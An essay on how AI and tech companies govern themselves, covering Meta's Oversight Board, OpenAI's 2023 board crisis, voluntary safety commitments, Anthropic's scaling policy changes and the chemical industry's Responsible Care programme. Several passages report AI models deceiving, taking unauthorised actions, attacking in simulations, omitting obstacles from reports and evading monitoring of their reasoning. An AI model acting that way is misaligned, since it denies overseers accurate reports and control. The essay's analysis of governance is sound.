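Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low. The board reviews appeals from users who think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave it up. Meta must follow the board's rulings on those posts, but it can reject the board's recommendations about the underlying rules (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*).

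This difference mattered in a 2023 case. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

The board can hear only a tiny share of disputes. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. It can still affect many more posts if Meta changes a rule in response, so its importance depends heavily on advice that Meta is free to reject.

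Reported figures can overstate how much Meta changes in response to that advice. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says Meta has implemented about 75% of the board's recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but includes those still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. If Meta was already doing something, the recommendation changed nothing, and work in progress may never be finished. The figure also counts a small clarification of a rule the same as a major reform.

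Meta also controls much of what the board sees. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed the extent of "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by politicians and celebrities extra review before removal. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about it. Meta can also make its largest decisions without consulting the board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and looser rules on hateful speech, and the board could only criticise how hastily Meta had acted.

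The board has more protection from its company than Google's council or Axon's board had. Meta funds the board through a trust, so it can't cut a member's pay over an unwelcome ruling. Meta can't easily dismiss the board, but it can let the trust run out of money. The trust started with $130 million, and MediaPost, citing Reuters, reports a further $13 million to keep the board running through 2028. That additional money had been in doubt, according to Social Media Today.

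### A board that dismissed the chief executive

OpenAI's board had far more formal power. In 2023 the company was controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors had a duty to put its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' returns. On 17 November four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public almost no details.

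Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

The evidence is mixed for the common view that this was a safety board losing to commercial interests. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On either account, the directors could not rely on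 what management told them. They also couldn't use their legal power once the staff were willing to leave, because the company would have been worth little without them.

Dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy way to stop a product, and OpenAI has since built a narrower check. The safety committee that its board formed in May 2024 included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Altman left the committee and the committee gained authority over releases. Company leaders brief it on safety tests, and OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. This contact gives the committee a way to learn of problems that management would rather not mention.

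### Staff whose job is ethics

Boards meet only occasionally, so most of the daily work falls to employees. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for employees who handle ethical problems across a technology company. These employees worked in an industry where engineers believed that clever people could work out the ethics for themselves, looked for technical fixes, and assumed that the market limited what a company could do. An ethics owner could therefore promote a new review process or a better tool, but had much less chance of persuading the company to give up a profitable product.

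In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found similar obstacles when they interviewed staff responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. Their companies had published principles, but product teams worked towards launch dates and had little reason to stop for a review. Managers rewarded progress on measurable targets, and prevented harms are difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships through which ethics staff got information and persuaded colleagues. No procedure obliged anyone to listen to ethics staff, so they risked their own reputations whenever they raised a problem. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

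Some employees who worked on ethics inside technology companies have lost their jobs. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct and security policies. A company can also close a whole team, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team during layoffs in early 2023, although it kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI.

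Nobody knows how often ethics staff succeed, because an employee who quietly persuades a team to drop a feature leaves little record of it.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that an internal check can bind a company comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more willing to go beyond its task. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it also tended not to check back for further directions.

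OpenAI had restrained itself before that year. In August it said it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also stopped some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

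The September decision was expensive for OpenAI, which makes it more credible. News of it came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson answers the suspicion that OpenAI was only generating excitement about its technology by saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI also had outside reasons to look careful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had just disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The internal check worked while OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny, and it may not work as well without that scrutiny.

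Outsiders could see that the model did not come out in October, but they could not check why. They would have needed the test scores, the score OpenAI required, and access to the model, while the public explanation gave only general descriptions. Neither Beaumont nor Jackson reports who made the decision, or whether the board's safety committee had to insist on it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a reviewer overruled managers who wanted to launch or everyone agreed, and only the first would really test the reviewer's power.

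The models that OpenAI did release give some idea of its standard. Jackson notes that the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models in simulations when the AI Security Institute tested it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's published results, in which the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI may have had good grounds for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's results and the standard required for release, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met that same standard.

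Holding back a release also leaves some risks in place. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, and several of its worst incidents involved models it was still using internally. It has therefore added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be the one to make it, since competitors may choose differently.

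### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of commercial pressure through its ownership. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) examines the two centres of control described in the company's October 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they should have less to gain from a hasty launch. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company.

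The trustees answer mainly to each other and to the trust's stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would choose their own successors. The public has no vote on who becomes a trustee, and the pool of candidates is small. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

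The founders answer to even fewer people. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the vote. That weakens their financial motive to take risks, but they would also lose less of their own money if they ran the company badly. Their control lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. They and the directors still have legal duties that a court can enforce, but those duties don't give the public a say in which risks are acceptable.

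The trustees also don't review products. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to act through directors, who could instruct the chief executive or replace him. This arrangement protects the directors from impatient shareholders better than OpenAI's structure did in 2023, but not from a mass resignation. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. If an amendment needs an ordinary shareholder vote, the founders could block it on their own.

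### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies use ethics boards and principles to look responsible and discourage legislation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argues that companies turn to ethics because it is vaguer than law and nobody can enforce it. A board can serve these purposes even if its members are sincere, and well-respected members may help most. The company can point to the board when a legislator proposes a new rule, while still choosing which questions the board hears.

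The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as an insider, having served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which Floridi credits with preparing the way for the AI Act. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), Metzinger says he worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Under pressure from industry representatives, the group dropped the phrase and listed these uses as "critical concerns". This is good evidence that companies used an ethics process to soften a proposal. Even so, a legal ban on social scoring soon followed in the AI Act, adopted in 2024.

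Meta's case is similar. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, when Meta's Oversight Board was already operating, so the board did not prevent regulation there. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but it had not done so before the board existed either. Showing that boards delay legislation would require knowing what legislators would have done without them, and neither side has much evidence on that.

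Defenders reply that boards can improve decisions that the law doesn't cover. The US Constitution prevents the government from deciding which lawful political posts a website should remove, so a private body has to decide, and a decision by an outside panel that publishes its reasons is better than an unexplained one by Meta's staff. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns against treating all ethical work in companies as public relations, because that would discard useful moral reasoning along with its misuse.

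The reply is a good reason to have such boards but a poor one to postpone a law that legislators could pass, because a company can withdraw its concessions. Axon's refusal to put face recognition on body cameras was its board's clearest success, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list of about 7,000 people.

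## Voluntary promises under competition

A company can make a concession harder to withdraw by promising it publicly. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law requires the company to keep it. Since 2023, leading AI companies have made voluntary commitments to two American presidents and to the governments at a summit in Seoul, and made others in December 2026 at a palace reception with King Charles. A company that keeps its word may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, although the rival will lose some trust.

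### Two companies and three months of testing

Suppose companies A and B have built similar AI models. Each can test its model for three more months or release it now. If they launch at the same time, each earns $600 million. If one launches first, it earns $1,000 million and the other earns $200 million. An untested model may fail in public. On average, that costs its maker $100 million. It also costs the other company $100 million, because customers lose confidence in AI products generally. The table gives the profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

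| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 600, 600 | 100, 900 |
| A releases now | 900, 100 | 400, 400 |

If B tests, A earns 900 by releasing and 600 by testing. If B releases, A earns 400 by releasing and 100 by testing. Whatever B does, A earns 300 more by releasing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and earn 400 each, although each would have earned 600 if both had tested. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all showed restraint, but each gains by not showing it. A promise to test changes nothing unless breaking it would cost the company more than the 300 it gains by releasing.

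If an untested model's failures cost its maker 500 instead of 100, and nothing else changes, both companies will test without any law or promise. A company that releases while its rival tests earns 500, less than the 600 it would earn by testing. If both release, each earns nothing, and either could earn 100 by testing instead. Early release brings in an extra 400 in sales whatever the rival does, so restraint is stable once a company expects its own failures to cost it more than 400. Failures can cost this much because customers leave a company whose product fails, or because the failure damages the company's own property.

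The table leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so its figures would be the same even if each untested release did them $1 billion of harm. If failures cost the companies nothing, the companies would earn 600 each whether they released together or tested together, and would have no reason even to want an agreement.

Companies also compete over more than one launch. Suppose each company tests until the other skips testing, then stops testing for good. A company that skips testing gains 300 once but loses 200 on every later launch, so it is worse off by the second later launch. This deters skipping only if each company can see what the other is doing and expects to compete with it for years. Anthropic doubted both conditions in June 2026, when it declined to call for an immediate pause by a single company. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that several leading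 developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. It added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret might take the lead.

### When companies have held back

Some of the restraint in 2026 resembles the second version of the example, in which failures are expensive for the company responsible. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only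 once their teams had met certain security criteria. OpenAI also paused training after the break-in at Hugging Face. These failures were public, and it was widely known whose models had caused them.

In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, though one day's share price is weak evidence that caution is good for business.

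Customers' reactions have been mixed. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to an Axios report summarised in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. But when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic.

All these pauses lasted only weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial". The three months in the example are twice as long. The harms were also the kind that quickly hurt the company itself. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a weapon, investigators might never learn which model had helped, so its maker's expected cost could stay low however many people died.

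### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. The promises included having people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and reporting what the models could and could not do. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

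Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure whether the companies kept their promises. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions closely based on the original wording, then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. For each question, a company scored one point if its documents showed that the answer was yes, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

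The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they are also large developers that signed in the first round, so the study can't show whether membership made any difference.

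The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17% on the three of the 30 questions that covered it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on these questions: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The other five averaged about half marks.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they had little to protect. For weight security, the score may reflect secrecy more than conduct. But rivals can't see this work either, so no company can tell whether it would be the only one paying for it.

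The scores can also be too generous. A company could earn the point for taking steps to protect children without showing that those steps had made any child safer. The study also did not establish what the companies would have done without the promises, so a developer that had always planned to test its models for dangerous abilities would get full credit for doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's business, and require the company to report publicly, perhaps after six months, what it did to meet each one.

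### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next major round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, where no company had signed the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, like OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds in its framework.

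A typical framework consists of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a chemical weapon, the company must add filters that block dangerous requests and improve its security against theft of the model. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the new safeguards are good enough.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and that 11 other companies had followed by March 2026. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline. Others met the deadline only loosely. By the Paris summit, Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models it was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three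 months and missed that date too. None of these companies faced a formal penalty.

Some companies wrote the collective action problem into their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI is being honest about competition, but under this clause the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others.

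*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to laboratories' voluntary commitments. Rost concluded that the commitments are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems, and rated their institutional design the weakest of the six, though these ratings are one analyst's judgement.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

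Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the most instructive case because the company publishes every version and explains its changes. Anthropic (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It graded those safeguards in "AI Safety Levels". More capable models would need higher levels, and Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

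Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in 2024 widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers believed the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

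On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The main changes were as follows.

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for the most capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Planned safeguards | Set out for two levels of capability ahead | Set out for the next level only |
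| Safety goals | Broad standards for future models | A public "roadmap" of non-binding goals, graded by Anthropic |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | In addition, a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, but it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

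Anthropic's main reason was what its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests had not shown clearly whether models had passed the thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people. American politics had also turned against regulation, and no company could meet one of the higher security standards without help from national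 security agencies.

Critics objected most to the loss of the promise to pause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have caused a public outcry, while a report that admits to high risk but defends the release will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. They argue that if competition is really the obstacle, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, made a similar complaint about the whole industry, telling Axios that the race might not have escalated "if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law".

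Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more favourable to the change than they began. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. If it had left the promise in place and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much its own models added to the risk. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better to admit such limits than to keep a promise the company won't honour.

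In the two-company example, the old promise (without its exception) meant testing regardless of what the rival did, even when this left the company with 100 and the rival with 900. The new one is closer to a promise to test if the rival tests. If both companies made that promise and could verify each other's conduct, both could end up testing. But both could also keep releasing without testing while each waited for evidence that the other had changed. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others fell short, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do. A secretive competitor can keep Anthropic's safeguards at the weaker level by not providing evidence.

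Whether the change makes the public less safe depends partly on what would have happened if one company had paused alone. Anthropic expected that this would let less careful companies take the lead. Williams and Freund think it might have been a credible warning that prompted others to act. No leading developer has paused long enough to test either prediction.

The first significant test of the new policy came in November, when Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. AI systems reach that threshold when they double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. The declaration fits the defenders' argument that a company will admit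 more when the consequences are milder. But misleading investors is illegal, so the law may partly explain the declaration. The critics can point out that under the 2025 policy, a model at this threshold would have required security against theft by states, which is now only recommended.

Anthropic can also change the policy again without anyone else's permission, because its own board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) lists both changes in its published log. Some later changes added scrutiny. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request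 outside review of the risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

The risk reports do give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues step by step that harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. It also includes a review of this argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

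### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest pledge is much less specific than any of these. In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British policy forum, held further confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

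There is no formal check on whether the companies comply. In the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the organisers explain that they did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and they name no monitor, reporting duty or deadline. The principles also carry no penalties, though Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that critics could later quote them back at the signatories. Even that would be difficult because, while Wang and colleagues could look for evidence that a company had hired outside testers, no comparable test would show whether a company had exercised "prudence at the frontier".

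The organisers wanted to state values that people could use to judge difficult choices. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the result but said engineers still had to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system, and be able to intervene when something goes wrong. A company that signed in December has not promised to do any of this in a form that anyone could check.

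### Promises as a trial run for law

Supporters of voluntary promises also value them as trials. A company can try a safety practice within months, change it if it works badly, and give legislators a working example to copy. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023. Anthropic also showed that a company could filter weapons requests at a reasonable cost, and some competitors adopted similar filters. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the White House accord of September 2026 as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

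Amodei (2026) believes that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. Restraint could plausibly benefit a company this way, as it does by winning customers in the second version of the example, but the evidence is his own recollection. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

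A trial is most useful to legislators when they can see its results, and one of Anthropic's roadmap goals comes close to allowing that. The company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marked the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared the method with what outsiders had found between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal and graded itself, but the promise had a date and a measure of success, so an inspector with access to the data could check the grade. Nobody could check most of the White House commitments this way, whatever the companies did in private.

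Trials can also go on too long. The companies that signed in 2023 expected their promises to last until regulation arrived, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, and three years later a different president collected a new set of promises. Nobody can show that the first set caused the delay. The companies' record shows which practices a voluntary trial is likely to miss. Competing companies will readily try filters, tests and reports they can afford, but they have little reason to try a safeguard so expensive that it works only if everyone adopts it. Security against theft by foreign states may be one such safeguard. Anthropic now recommends it to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt it alone, so legislators who want to require it may have no working example to copy.

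## Industry bodies that police their own members

If a safeguard is worth adopting only when every competitor adopts it, companies can try to bind one another to it through an industry body. American chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and video game publishers each created such a body after they had lost the public's trust and governments were threatening to intervene. The three bodies have had very different results.

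### How an industry body works

A company joins an industry body by paying dues and accepting its code. Members' staff usually help write the code because they know the work. Each member then reports, typically once a year, on how well it is following the code. Some bodies rely on these reports alone, while others also send reviewers, who may be the body's employees, experts on loan from other members (peer review) or an outside firm. If a member falls short, the body can offer help, embarrass its managers in front of their peers, fine it or expel it.

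Companies need a reason to accept an industry body's rules, since those that stay out still benefit from the industry's better reputation. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

Weak members are another problem. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two forms of it, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when the companies with the worst records are the most eager to join, because they gain the most from looking respectable. Moral hazard occurs when a company joins but skips the work because outsiders can't tell.

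Suppose that belonging to a respected safety programme is worth $3 million a year to a chemical company, because permits are easier to get and neighbours are less worried, and that following the programme's code costs $2 million a year. A member that follows the code gains $1 million a year, while one that signs it and ignores it gains the full $3 million until somebody finds out. If many members ignore the code, accidents will eventually discredit the programme, and the honest members will lose the benefits they paid for.

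An industry code can give careless members cover, which King and Lenox (2000) call a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure differently, which helps outsiders identify the careless ones. A shared code makes the companies look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

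### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little for its reputation by itself. In 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, who made most of the country's chemicals, ratified Responsible Care, a programme that was mandatory for all members.

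The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed procedures but did not specify how clean or safe companies had to be. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, since it limits how far competitors can jointly punish one another.

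In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but the reviewers looked at companies' procedures and did not check whether they were obeying the law. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to provide the information.

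### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

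In 1990 the members polluted more than comparable companies, as adverse selection would predict, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the members were not necessarily polluting more than before. However, only the non-members began to improve faster after 1990.

The members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox therefore ran an analysis that removed fixed differences between companies. In that analysis, the difference in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although the method had less data to draw on because few companies joined or left during the period. Their data give no sign that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

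*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period, with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from companies' reasons for joining. For example, local pressure might force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, so joining would cost Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. That pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana, so they could use such pressures to estimate how membership affected pollution there.

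Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly three and a half years of typical reductions. The method assumes that companies don't apply what they learn at one plant to their others. The size of the effect also depends on the sample and the method. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average change in pollution per employee, and increases of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. None of these results suggests that the programme made plants cleaner on average.

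The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 for non-members, according to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members may have run more dangerous plants. After allowing for this, the economists estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

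That estimate is probably too high. It implies that members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other companies' plants. It was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is a cut of roughly 30%, given the members' actual accident rate, and would still be a large benefit from a programme that did not punish any members.

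Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the safety and pollution results to who pays. Accidents cost a company money in liability claims and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them cheaply by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Workers also had an interest in a safer plant. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, so a company could release them at little cost. The programme seems to have helped companies act in their own interests, but failed to get them to spend money for other people's benefit.

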